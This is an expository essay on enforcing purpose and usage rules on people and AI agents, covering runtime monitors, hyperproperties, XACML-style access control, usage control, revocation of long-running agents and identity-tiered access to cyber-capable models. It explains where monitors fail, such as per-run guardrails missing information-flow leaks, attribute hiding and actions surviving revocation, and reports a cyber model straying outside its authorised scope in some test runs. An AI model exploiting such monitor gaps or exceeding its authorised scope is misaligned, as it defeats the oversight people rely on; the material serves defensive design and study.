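Unlike an audit, which can take place afterwards, a monitor has to decide while a program is running. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor that follows a program's steps and halts it before a forbidden one can enforce only "safety properties". These are rules that some bad thing never happens, so every violation occurs at a definite point in the run and nothing later can undo it.

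"Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property. The monitor only needs to record whether the program has read a file. If it has, the monitor halts the program when it next tries to send a message.

"Nobody waits forever for access" is not a safety property, because at any moment the person waiting might still get access later. A 60-second limit makes the rule a safety property, but a halting monitor still cannot enforce it, because time keeps passing after the monitor stops the program. Schneider's result is therefore an upper limit on what a halting monitor can enforce. Like any reference monitor, a halting monitor must also receive every relevant step.

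Monitors that can do more than halt a program can enforce more rules. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. If the rule is that a confirmation must follow every payment, such a monitor can hold a payment until the program issues the confirmation, then release both. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that a gate in front of an AI agent's tools cannot enforce this rule if it must decide on each action as it comes. If the gate allows an irreversible payment, it cannot undo it when no confirmation follows, and if it blocks the payment, it obstructs an agent that was about to confirm.

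Halting and editing monitors examine only one run at a time. This limits their ability to enforce rules about information flow, which forbid secret information from influencing an output. Whether a secret influenced an output depends on what the output would have been in a run with a different secret. Computer scientists call such rules hyperproperties because they apply to sets of runs, and Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) surveys the mathematics behind them.

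Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, use the example of an AI assistant that schedules meetings. It may reveal when its user is free but must not let the reasons for busy periods affect what it offers. Suppose that the same times are free in two different weeks. In one week, a busy period is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers Tuesday. In the other, it is a confidential job interview and the assistant offers Thursday. Each message is harmless, but the difference between them depends on the interview. They write the rule as a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

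if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

Here "low" is the request and the declared purpose, "hi" is the sensitive context, D selects the part of the context that the purpose allows the assistant to use, and α selects what matters in the assistant's output. If two runs have the same request, declared purpose and permitted context, the assistant must disclose the same thing in both.

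A short proof shows why a monitor that judges runs one by one fails. Every run agrees with itself, so any single run satisfies the rule. A monitor that never raises false alarms therefore can't flag any single run, so it misses every violation, however intelligent it is. Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as judges. The models approved almost all the individual actions, but flagged the violation when they saw both runs together. None of the six commercial and research guardrails they surveyed compares runs. If the assistant's behaviour is partly random, as a language model's usually is, even comparing runs gives only statistical evidence.

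Pandey and colleagues call this a purpose rule, but, like the 2013 account, it restricts which information may influence an output. It does not depend on why the user wanted the meeting.

### The argument from unobservable purpose

The case against enforcing purpose limitations by machine rests on three premises:

1. A purpose rule forbids an act because of the reason behind it.
2. The same visible act can serve an allowed reason or a forbidden one.
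3. A monitor decides only on what it observes.

The conclusion is that no monitor can enforce the rule exactly, by blocking every forbidden act and no permitted one.

Suppose a discharge letter after knee surgery recommends six weeks of physiotherapy at the hospital's private clinic. One doctor recommends the clinic because it is the best place for the patient, and another because the marketing office asked doctors to mention it. The letters and the logs are identical. A monitor that blocks such letters with probability p wrongly stops the first doctor with probability p and misses the second with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, so reducing one increases the other.

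#### Could the rule use visible facts instead of reasons?

The hospital could avoid the problem by rewriting its rule. Patients may care little about a doctor's motives as long as they receive no advertising, and advertising has visible features, such as who receives it and how much is sent. The new rule might let the application send only one letter per hospital stay, and only to the patient's registered family doctor. Ray shows that a gate can enforce rules like this exactly. His examples include a daily cap on payments to any recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

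But the new rule has the same weakness as the deployment restrictions used in place of purpose limitations. It blocks a letter to a specialist the patient needs to see, and it allows the physiotherapy letter because that is a single letter to the family doctor. A stricter rule can enforce the intended one, as Schneider explains, but it may block more permitted acts. For example, banning all mention of the hospital's paid services would block the physiotherapy letter, but it would also block every honest recommendation of those services.

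Substitutes like these may well be the best policy for the hospital, but they replace the purpose rule with a different one. The survey supports the premise that the original rule is about reasons, since most respondents changed their verdict when only the case worker's goal changed.

#### Do longer records separate the reasons?

An act that is ambiguous on its own may be less so as part of a pattern. If the log records referrals by the doctor with the private practice but not whether each X-ray was clear, any one referral could be for treatment. But over 200 patients, a doctor who refers only patients with unclear X-rays should make about 20 referrals, while one who refers everybody for the fee makes 200. The hospital could likewise compare how many discharge letters recommended its clinic before and after the marketing office's request.

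This objection narrows the argument considerably, because a pattern of actions can expose people whose forbidden reason leads them to act differently often enough. It would not expose a doctor who makes 25 referrals, since chance alone would produce at least that many about one time in seven. A monitor that has to rule on the first letter has no pattern to use, and even a clear pattern doesn't show which individual letters were improper.

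Sometimes the two reasons recommend the same act in every case, so no history of actions can show which one the person followed. Tschantz and colleagues think this matters little, because the person is still doing the right things, even if for the wrong reasons. That is persuasive for the referral of an unclear X-ray, which the patient needed anyway, but less so for reading a chart, because the reader remembers its contents and can use them later where no log records it.

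#### Can an AI model infer the reason?

A monitor could also use a language model to judge intent from context. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) treats judging whether an agent's action fits its user's intent as the core problem in securing agents. It distinguishes systems that infer the intent from those that ask people to express it through policies, approvals and settings. Asking for a stated purpose returns to the label account, which relies on honest labels.

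Inferring an agent's purpose does help to protect it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that builds a profile of an agent's purpose from the organisation's policies, the agent's role and the developer's configuration. Checking inputs against this profile raised the rate of successful protection to 85%, from 78% with an existing filter. Other designs limit how much depends on the model's inference. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026), Zheng, Zhang and Mao have a language model propose short-lived permissions for the current task, and a conventional program checks them before any action takes effect.

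A monitor that infers purpose still bases its decisions on what it observes, so the third premise holds, though the amount it can observe changes. Ray's analysis shows that, for a single decision based on given information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of wrongly blocked actions, which no model or combination of models can beat. More information can lower that limit, but if the information is the same for both reasons, as with the two physiotherapy letters, inference does not help.

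An AI system can give the hospital more evidence of a user's purpose than it has when a person reads a chart, because users have to tell the model what they want. Somebody who types "persuade her to book with our clinic" has recorded the reason. But somebody who wants to hide it can ask for "a letter recommending physiotherapy".

The hospital can also run the model again, which it cannot do with a doctor. It could give the model the same record many times, changing only the patient's insurance, and check whether the model recommends the private clinic more often. Pandey and colleagues say a monitor needs this kind of comparison. It would show whether insurance influences the drafts, but not why the doctor asked for one.

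Inferring the purpose of a request also cannot establish how the result will be used later. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that turns a user's request into a short-lived certificate for particular actions, and states that the certificate does not prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose. A ward doctor may save a draft purely to treat the patient, and the marketing office may find it three weeks later. The monitor could not have detected a forbidden purpose when it approved the request, because nobody had one yet.

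## Attribute-based access control

A hospital's computers hold many facts about a doctor, a patient and a request to open a record, but they cannot observe why the doctor opens it. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) is a standard way to decide requests using such facts. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method of deciding requests by evaluating attributes against a policy. The attributes describe the requester, the resource, the requested action and, in some cases, circumstances such as the time of day.

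An older method, the access list, names the people who may open each file. A hospital using access lists would have to edit them whenever a patient arrived or a doctor changed wards. With ABAC, it can write one rule that lets the ward doctor treating a patient open that patient's file, and rely on the ward's own system to track who is treating whom.

### From request to verdict

The best-known language for writing ABAC policies is XACML, which the standards body OASIS maintains. The established version is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017). OASIS's draft successor, *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), generalises the model so that it no longer depends on one file format.

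When a doctor presses the button for a discharge letter, a system of this kind would handle the request for the patient's record as follows:

1. The enforcement point in front of the record store holds the request.
2. A translating component, the context handler, puts the request into a standard form that lists the doctor's login, the record, the action "read" and the time.
3. The context handler collects the facts that the request lacks. The personnel database supplies the doctor's role and departments, and the ward system supplies the names of the doctors treating the patient.
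4. The decision point finds the policies that cover the request and evaluates their rules. Each rule has a condition and an effect, either Permit or Deny. A rule whose condition is true returns its effect, and a rule whose condition is false returns NotApplicable. If an error prevents the evaluation, the rule returns Indeterminate.
5. A combining algorithm merges the results into one verdict.
6. The enforcement point releases the record or refuses.

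When rules disagree, the combining algorithm determines the decision. Under "deny-overrides", a single Deny outweighs any number of Permits, and "permit-overrides" does the reverse. Under "first-applicable", the first rule that applies determines the decision, so reordering the rules can change the result.

### A policy for patient records

The hospital's policy for reading records might contain three rules:

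1. Permit if the requester is a ward doctor treating this patient, the request is for one record, and the purpose is treatment.
2. Permit if the requester is an emergency doctor who has declared an emergency, the request is for one record, and the purpose is treatment.
3. Deny if the requester's departments include marketing.

The combining algorithm is deny-overrides, and the enforcement point refuses everything except a Permit. Each of the following requests declares treatment as its purpose:

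| Request | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ward doctor asks for the record of a patient she is treating | Permit | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | Permit |
| The same doctor asks for her neighbour's record | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable | NotApplicable |
| A ward doctor who works for the marketing office on Fridays asks for the record of a patient she is treating | Permit | NotApplicable | Deny | Deny |

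The second request fails only because of how the hospital set up its enforcement point. OASIS gives a similar example of a company whose only rule lets people with a company email address do anything. An outsider asks to read his own medical record. No rule applies to him, so the verdict is NotApplicable. A "deny-biased" enforcement point refuses the request, but one that blocked only explicitly denied requests would let him read the record.

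The third verdict is wrong on most days, because the doctor needs the record to treat her patient. Switching to permit-overrides would let her read it then, but also on Fridays, when she writes advertisements. No combining algorithm can fix this, so the hospital needs another attribute, such as which of her two jobs the doctor has logged in for.

### Purpose trees

The policy above treats purpose as one more attribute and compares it with a single word. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, worked out a fuller version. They arrange an organisation's purposes in a tree, with general purposes at the top and special cases below. A hospital's tree might look like this:

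- Any purpose
  - Care
    - Treatment
      - Discharge letter
      - Referral
    - Quality audit
  - Billing
  - Marketing
    - Paid services
    - Newsletter

Each piece of data has two labels, a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it. Prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything below it and everything above it. If AIP\* and PIP\* are the allowed and prohibited sets after this expansion, the system grants access for a purpose AP if and only if

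AP ∈ AIP\* and AP ∉ PIP\*

Suppose the hospital relaxed its rules to allow the use of postal addresses for any purpose except marketing. The expanded allowed set would be the whole tree, and the expanded prohibited set would contain marketing, paid services, newsletter and "any purpose". A request for billing would pass and one for a newsletter would fail. A request for "any purpose" would also fail because it would include marketing, which is why a prohibition spreads upwards. This can surprise people. If a patient prohibited the use of her record for quality audits, for example, a request labelled "care" would fail too, and her doctor would have to declare the narrower purpose of treatment.

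The labels can cover a whole table, a column, a row or a single entry, so one patient can accept the newsletter while another refuses it. Byun and colleagues give each purpose its own binary digit, so the computer needs only two elementary operations to check a request against a label. Where labels differ between patients, the system adds this check to the database query, which then returns only the entries that pass.

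This design controls what leaves the database but does not track the data afterward, since Byun and colleagues set aside questions of information flow. Once the language model has turned a record into a letter, the letter has no label unless another mechanism adds one.

### Who supplies the purpose

Everything in this scheme depends on the purpose that accompanies the request, and Byun and colleagues consider three ways to obtain it.

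The simplest way to determine a user's purpose is to ask. In one design, the user adds a few words to the database query, such as "FOR marketing". The paper acknowledges that this requires "complete trust on the users". The check records the stated purpose without verifying it, so a marketing employee who types "treatment" instead passes. The declaration still has some value because the log then contains a false statement under the employee's name, which the hospital can use in a disciplinary hearing.

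The second way is to register each application with a purpose, so that every request from the discharge-letter application counts as treatment. The marketing employee can no longer choose the stated purpose, provided that the hospital controls who can use the application. Byun and colleagues warn that this method does not work for complex applications that use data for several purposes. A language model behind a chat window is such an application. The hospital can reasonably register a purpose for a button that produces one kind of letter, but no single purpose describes the requests from a general assistant connected to the same records.

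The system can also infer the purpose from context. In one example, an employee in the shipping department looks up a customer's address during business hours with a particular application, and the system infers that the purpose is shipping. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) also verifies the purpose from attributes of the requester and the context. A hospital's system might accept "discharge letter" as a purpose only from a doctor treating the patient, and only on the day the patient goes home.

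An inferred purpose is harder to fake than a declared one, but it is coarser, because everything the doctor does in that situation receives the same label. It also adds no information. If the system infers the purpose from the doctor's role, the application and the date, the hospital could write an equivalent policy using only those three attributes. The purpose label makes the policy easier to read and maintain, but it does not help the decision point distinguish good reasons from bad ones. A declared purpose does add information, but the system cannot confirm it.

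### How the verdict goes wrong

Suppose the personnel database fails to return the departments of the doctor who works for marketing on Fridays. If the decision point treats the missing answer as an empty list, rule 3 does not apply and rule 1 permits the request, so the doctor gains access because information about her is missing. Requesters who present their own attributes, for example as digital certificates, can cause this deliberately by leaving one out. In 2012, the computer scientists Jason Crampton and Charles Morisset examined how to restrict a policy language so that such "attribute hiding" is less likely to benefit the requester.

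One remedy is to fetch attributes from a trusted source and mark them as mandatory, which XACML allows. If the department attribute is missing, rule 3 becomes Indeterminate, and so does the overall verdict, because rule 3 might have denied the request. The decision point tracks which verdicts the failed rule could have produced, but OASIS specifies that it returns a plain Indeterminate, and the hospital's enforcement point then refuses access. This closes the gap, but while the personnel database is down, rule 3 fails for everyone and no doctor can open any record. Emergency doctors are also blocked because rule 2 is part of the same policy, so the hospital needs a separate emergency route.

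Another remedy is to write only rules that grant access. The hospital could delete rule 3 and add "on clinical duty" as a condition in the other two rules, so that a missing attribute could only cause access to be denied. Someone would then have to keep a record of whether each doctor is on clinical duty, even though the exclusion applies to only one of them.

Attributes can also be out of date. If a doctor leaves the ward on Friday and a clerk updates the ward system on Monday, she can read her former patients' records all weekend. Looking up attributes for each request instead of using stored copies shortens the delay, but it adds lookups that can fail, and it doesn't help while the ward system itself is out of date. An attribute may also change after the access decision. Usage control addresses this by continuing to make decisions during use.

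Large rule sets contain mistakes that nobody notices. Twenty yes-or-no attributes have 1,048,576 possible combinations, too many to check by hand, and even a short policy can contain a gap. OASIS illustrates its draft with four rules for medical records. One lets a primary care physician write to a patient's medical data, provided that the patient receives an email. None lets the physician read the record, yet the sample request that follows comes from a physician who wants to read one. Analysis programs can search a policy for such gaps, or list the requests whose verdict would change after an edit, but a person has to state what the policy should achieve. A program can prove that no rule lets physicians read records, but it can flag this as a mistake only if someone has specified that physicians should be able to read them.

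The last failure occurs even when every attribute is correct. A ward doctor opens the record of a patient she is treating, as rule 1 permits, and passes the patient's phone number to the marketing office. The hospital can narrow the rules so each person can reach fewer records, and it can audit the logs afterwards, which takes staff time. It can also require a second person's approval, since OASIS designed the language to handle requests involving several people, such as a large financial transaction. Approval might suit a search across all patients by diagnosis, but for single records it would delay care, and the approver would have little more information about the doctor's reasons than the computer has.

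### Identity-checked access to AI models

AI developers now apply the same kind of check to their models' most dangerous abilities. The most developed programmes are in cybersecurity, where a request for code that exploits a known flaw may come from someone testing a fix or someone planning an attack.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how a user's status changes the response to the same prompt. With standard access, the model refused to write an exploit for a published flaw, but it wrote the exploit for a user with "trusted access". The trusted-access version refused the next request, for a test against a live website, but a more permissive model for specially approved users built the attack.

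By August, the programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the general model complied with 1.5% of requests for advanced attack techniques from ordinary users and 2.0% from Blue users, while the specialised model reserved for Red users complied with 95.0%. Compliance with these requests therefore depends almost entirely on whether OpenAI has approved the customer for the Red tier.

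Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Red Team Access, for organisations that carry out authorised attacks to test defences, allows up to 75 users. Specialized Access, for tests of systems such as power grids, allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic works with the US government to review each applicant.

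The two companies establish the relevant attributes in very different ways:

| Attribute | How the developer establishes it |
|---|---|
| A person's identity | Anthropic asks for a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
| An organisation's identity | Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and registration number |
| Professional standing | For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts evidence such as security certifications, credit for discovering a flaw, or a redacted test report |
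| Account security | The organisation attests to its controls, and Anthropic's console checks some settings, such as how soon access keys expire |
| Network | OpenAI by default accepts API requests for its newest cyber model only from approved networks |
| Intended use | The applicant describes it |
| Permission to test a system | In-house testing teams confirm to Anthropic that someone with authority over the system approves each test in advance |

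A reviewer can check the documents behind the first three attributes, and software can check the network on every request. The last two attributes distinguish a test from an attack, but the developer has to rely largely on what the applicant says about them before anyone submits a prompt.

Making access keys expire is a direct remedy for stale attributes, because a key proves only that its holder once had permission. For Defense Access, Anthropic currently requires keys that expire within seven days, so a stolen key stops working within a week. From 15 December 2026 it will no longer accept such keys at that tier, and customers will have to prove their identity another way, which will take some engineering work.

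Developers also use facts about an organisation to predict what will happen to the model's output. Under an October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass on or repurpose the capabilities. Since this prediction is about a group, Anthropic may reject a careful applicant and admit a careless one from another industry.

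Google discloses less about who qualifies for access. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers early access to "high-priority defenders", such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. Google had not published its selection criteria when it announced a restricted cybersecurity model in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026).

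Governments can also require developers to restrict access by attribute. *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners approved by the US administration. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two models offline days after their release to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. An email address and a payment card do not establish a customer's nationality, and a developer that does not know whether its customers have a required attribute can be sure of complying only by refusing everyone.

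### What the developer cannot know after granting access

In May, OpenAI wrote that it could responsibly widen access only with more certainty about who its users are, what they are targeting and whether they have permission to do the work. Identity checks mainly help with the first. Even then, they show only who opened the account, and a colleague can still use it from an unlocked computer.

The developer has much less evidence about the target. The prompt in OpenAI's live-website example includes a web address but no information about who owns it. OpenAI trained its newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports a test in which the assigned target was surrounded by easy but forbidden ones. The model went outside its scope in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. This training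 helps honest researchers keep the model within scope. However, the researcher defines the scope, so a dishonest one can list somebody else's server, and a model that stays within that scope will attack it.

Monitoring can reveal some misuse after approval. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data, and it may withdraw access at any time. It also prohibits certain conduct at every tier, including extortion and "any request with stated malicious intent". That last ban does not cover users who keep their malicious intent to themselves.

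Both companies also try to stop approved customers from passing on their access. A hospital that hires an outside firm to test its network cannot lend the firm its own Anthropic approval, so the firm has to apply for itself. If Anthropic also approves the firm's service for clients, the firm's staff operate the model and the hospital receives only a finished report. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar arrangement, in which the approved partner keeps access to the model. But the firm's report may explain how to break into the hospital's records system, and neither developer can see who reads it. A tester could sell a copy a month later even if every request they sent to the model was within the rules.

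## Usage control and obligations

An attribute-based system decides once, when the request arrives. A doctor who opens a record at ten o'clock can still be reading it at noon, even if the ward gave the patient to a colleague at half past ten. Usage control (UCON) repeats the decision for as long as the use lasts, and can make access depend on somebody performing a duty. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, built the standard version from three kinds of test:

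- Authorizations (A) check attributes of the requester and the resource, as ABAC does.
- Obligations (B, the word's second letter) check whether somebody has done a required thing, such as accepting a licence agreement.
- Conditions (C) check circumstances that belong to neither the requester nor the resource, such as the time of day or whether the system is under attack.

A system can run each test before use begins ("pre") or repeatedly during use ("on", for ongoing). Use can also change some attributes, such as a customer's prepaid credit, which falls with every song played. Park and Sandhu call these attributes mutable, unlike a job title, which changes only when an administrator edits it.

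### The core notation

Two lines express the authorization tests for a subject s (the requester), an object o (the resource) and a right r (such as reading):

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

ATT(s) and ATT(o) are the attributes of the subject and the object. The first line means that the system may allow the use only if the test beforehand passes. Passing is not sufficient, so a designer can add lines for obligations and conditions that must also all hold. The second line means that the system stops the use if the ongoing test fails. The procedures preUpdate, onUpdate and postUpdate change attributes before, during and after use.

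Six tests and four options for updating attributes (never, before use, during use or after use) make 24 combinations, of which Park and Sandhu keep 16. They exclude updates during use when all tests happen before use, because those updates could affect only later requests. They also exclude all updates for conditions, because checking a condition such as the time doesn't change anyone's attributes.

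The same rule can often fit more than one category. Park and Sandhu show three ways to write the rule that a junior doctor may operate only with a senior doctor present. The rule can treat the senior doctor's presence as an attribute, treat the senior doctor's agreement to attend as an obligation, or take a condition from the duty roster. These versions rely on different evidence. A roster shows who should be in the building, which is weaker evidence than a senior doctor's agreement to come.

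### A session that ends midway

Suppose the hospital lets the drafting application read a record on these terms:

allowed(s, o, read) ⇒ patient(o) ∈ treats(s)

allowed(s, o, read) ⇒ preFulfilled(s, discharge date, confirm)

stopped(s, o, read) ⇐ patient(o) ∉ treats(s)

stopped(s, o, read) ⇐ pages(s) > 40

The doctor must confirm the discharge date before the session starts, and must be treating the patient when it starts and throughout. The session ends if the model reads more than 40 pages. An ongoing update adds 1 to pages(s) each time the model reads a page.

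Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues, in *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, give every session a state, which the last column shows:

| Time | Event | Pages read | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The doctor presses the button for a letter | 0 | Requesting |
| 10:01 | The doctor confirms the discharge date, and the system permits access | 0 | Accessing |
| 10:02 | The model reads the notes on this stay | 25 | Accessing |
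| 10:05 | The doctor asks about an old allergy, and the model reads notes from earlier years | 40 | Accessing |
| 10:06 | The model reads one more page | 41 | Revoked |

Reading the pages raised the page count until the fourth rule applied, without an administrator changing it. If a clerk had assigned the patient to another doctor at 10:03, the third rule would have ended the session then. *Integrating Usage Control into Distributed Ledger Technology for Internet of Things Privacy* (2023) describes a system in which the component that detects such a change sends a "revokeAccess" message to the enforcement point.

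Revocation prevents further reading, but the 41 pages are already in the model's prompt and the draft may repeat them. Deleting the pages is an obligation to be met after use, which the core of UCON does not cover. Zhang and colleagues explain that the system checks nothing after a session ends. Park and Sandhu set aside "global obligations", such as a monthly payment, because failing to meet one can affect only future requests. The hospital's 30-day deletion rule is a global obligation. Later work has broadened the model, and the survey *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022) includes obligations before, during and after access.

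### Duties by time and by control

*On Obligations* (Hilty, Basin and Pretschner, 2005) uses "obligation" only for duties concerning the future, and distinguishes those with a deadline, such as "delete within 30 days", from those that apply indefinitely, such as "do not pass this on". A supplier can fulfil an obligation with a deadline once and for all, and a breach becomes certain only when the deadline passes. Compliance with an indefinite obligation is never complete, because the supplier could still breach it at any time.

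The same researchers also sorted obligations by what the party that hands over the data can do about them. Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006), in *Distributed Usage Control*, call an obligation controllable if that party can ensure that the recipient complies, and observable if it can at least find out whether the recipient did. It has to trust the recipient with everything else. The answer depends on the available mechanisms, so the same duty can fall into different classes on different machines:

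| Rule | When it applies | On the hospital's own systems | On a supplier's systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete working copies within 30 days | After use, with a deadline | Controllable, because a program can delete them | Trusted, or partly observable through an audit |
| Notify the patient of each use | At or soon after each use | Controllable, because the system can send the notice | Trusted, unless the hospital receives proof of each notice |
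| Do not use for marketing | During and after use, indefinitely | Controllable only as far as purpose labels are correct | Trusted |

*Enforcing the GDPR* (Hublet, Basin and Krstić, 2023) presents a system that covers much of the middle column. It runs web applications in an environment that tags each piece of personal data and follows it through the program. A separate enforcer can block some actions, cause others and only observe the rest. For example, if someone asks an application to erase their data, the enforcer orders the erasure either at once or after a set period of at most 30 days. It can also make the application notify every other organisation that received the data. Hublet and colleagues tested the system on three applications, including one that managed health records, and report that it slowed them only modestly.

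The same environment can enforce a rule that a person's data must never influence marketing output. It tracks which outputs the data influences, but relies on a label for each output's purpose, and that label can be false, just as a purpose label on a request can.

Many organisations have not automated even deletion. The law firm Reed Smith summarises a report by Europe's data protection authorities on how organisations handled erasure in 2025. Two persistent weaknesses were that organisations did not classify their data systematically and had no automated deletion labels in their computer systems. A program cannot delete working copies on day 30 if nothing in the system distinguishes them from permanent records.

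### Replacing a duty that nobody can observe

The hospital cannot look inside a supplier's machines, so it needs a different duty that it can check. Hilty and colleagues work through an example in which one government agency gives data to another, which must delete them within 90 days. With the hospital's 30 days, their method works as follows:

1. Before receiving any records, the supplier agrees to audits and to a penalty.
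2. On day 30, the hospital decides whether to investigate. If so, it sends a request to an independent auditor.
3. The auditor replies by day 31 if the supplier has failed to delete the records.
4. The hospital then imposes the penalty.

The supplier's agreement is now a condition of access, and the hospital or the auditor performs every later step. Pretschner and colleagues compare this approach with traffic cameras, which cannot stop drivers from running a red light but let the police fine them.

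At minimum, they also require that breaking the new duty imply having broken the old one. This protects suppliers that comply, but it does not guarantee that the hospital will catch one that doesn't. The new rule is also weaker in several ways. The penalty comes only after the supplier has kept the records too long. The method also assumes that the auditor can tell whether the records are gone, which Pretschner and colleagues concede is difficult. An auditor may be able to confirm that the supplier's computers ran the deletion commands, but still not know about a backup that nobody mentioned.

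Hilty and colleagues prove that a supplier that breaks the rule is certain to pay the penalty only if the hospital investigates every violation. With random audits, compliance depends on whether the expected penalty deters the supplier. If the hospital audits one supplier in ten and the penalty is €50,000, the expected penalty for keeping the records is €5,000, which will not deter a supplier if the records are worth more than that to it.

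The hospital can instead require the supplier to deliver evidence regularly, or release the records only into software that restricts what the supplier can do with them. None of these methods suits every duty. Hilty and colleagues point out that a ban on sharing data is hard to audit, because anyone could have the data.

The marketing rule has the same difficulty, though the hospital could detect some breaches by adding a few invented patients, with real postal addresses, to the records it shares. An advertisement sent to one of those addresses would be strong evidence of misuse. This method resembles the watermarks that Pretschner and colleagues mention for tracing illegal copies. It would not detect a supplier that uses the records to decide which services to advertise but never writes to the invented patients.

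### Revocation that comes too late

Zhang and colleagues assume in their model that every update takes effect instantly, but acknowledge that real updates can be delayed or fail. Data can also change while a request is pending. Suppose a clerk removes a patient from the doctor's list in the two seconds between the request and the grant. Zhang and colleagues list three possible rules, under which the test applies when the request arrives, when the system grants access, or throughout the interval. They choose the first, which is the least restrictive, so the doctor gets access. If the system also runs an ongoing test, it ends the session shortly afterwards.

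The gap is much wider when an AI agent has already passed work to other systems. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a task that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with an outside provider. The operator successfully cancels the task, revokes its credential and sees the process exit, but another machine can still pick up the message and complete the reservation. In the hospital, a letter that the model queued at 10:05 could leave the mail server at 10:08, two minutes after the system revoked the session.

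In Zhu and Wang's remedy, the operator first withdraws the authority at its source, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Every system that could still carry out an action then installs a "fence", which refuses anything that depends on the old authority. A coordinating program collects signed reports from these systems and accounts for messages in transit between them. It declares the shutdown complete only if the reports agree and nothing is missing. Otherwise, it reports that work is still live or that the outcome is indeterminate, and it never counts a timeout as success.

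In the paper's tests, an action scheduled before the shutdown still went through when the operator only cancelled the task or only withdrew the authority. Fences blocked it, even after a restart. The method also lets a shared service keep working for other users whose permissions are still valid, so the mail server can keep sending other doctors' letters. It cannot undo what happened before the fences were in place, or certify a shutdown involving an outside system that cannot block old requests, let them expire or report on them.

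### Contradictory and unclear rules

Pretschner and colleagues note that an organisation may have to store data for at least 30 days, or for at most 30 days. If a law requires the first and a contract the second, the organisation can comply with both only by deleting the data exactly on day 30. If the law instead requires at least 60 days, the organisation cannot comply with both. A program can detect this conflict in advance if both rules are written in a formal language such as the one Hilty and colleagues use.

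Other conflicts appear only when somebody works through the consequences. Log entries count as working copies under the hospital's rule, so the hospital deletes them after 30 days. An auditor who arrives after three months to look for marketing misuse will find no log entries from the first two months. The hospital could keep a reduced log of who used the application and when, without patient details, but it would have to amend its deletion rule first. Similarly, the hospital cannot notify a patient if the notice falls due after it has deleted its only copy of the patient's address.

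Some rules are consistent but don't fully specify what the system should do. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, ten people can use a resource at once, and when an eleventh arrives, the system admits that person and ends the session that started earliest. If two people arrive together, two copies of the decision point may both pick the same session to end, which leaves eleven users until the next check. Zhang and colleagues exclude such interactions between sessions from their policies.

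In *Specifying a Usage Control System*, Schöpp, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that the XACML standard specifies attribute-based policies well enough, but that continuous decisions make it much harder to state what a system should do. They identify problems with ongoing control, obligations and simultaneous use. To resolve these for UCON+, a later version of the model, they wrote its intended behaviour in a logic programming language, so that a computer can work out what a given policy requires. Engineers can use a precise specification to test whether a product behaves as intended, though the hospital still has to decide how it wants the product to behave.

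### Obligations on whoever runs a model

A model's operator can reliably enforce some obligations because its own software both checks whether they have been met and releases the response. If responses must be logged, for example, the software can write the log entry first and return the response only if the entry was saved.

A rate limit works like prepaid credit in Park and Sandhu's model:

allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ credit(s) ≥ value(o, r)

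preUpdate: credit(s) = credit(s) − value(o, r)

If each draft uses one credit and a doctor receives 60 credits a day, the software refuses the sixty-first request. The limit would hardly affect a doctor's ordinary work. It would not stop anybody from writing a single advertisement, but an employee who wanted personalised advertisements for 5,000 former patients would need 84 days to produce them from one account.

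Human approval is an obligation that someone other than the requester may have to perform. In Park and Sandhu's example, an operation can go ahead only after the patient agrees to a consent form. The hospital can likewise block a letter from being sent until a doctor signs it, though a signature does not prove that the doctor read it.

An operator can also respond to changed circumstances without ending a session. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends UCON so that an agent has only as much freedom to act as the current evidence justifies. For example, if the hospital's monitoring software failed, an agent might be barred from sending letters but still allowed to save drafts.

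None of these controls reaches a copy of an open-weight model that an employee runs on a laptop.

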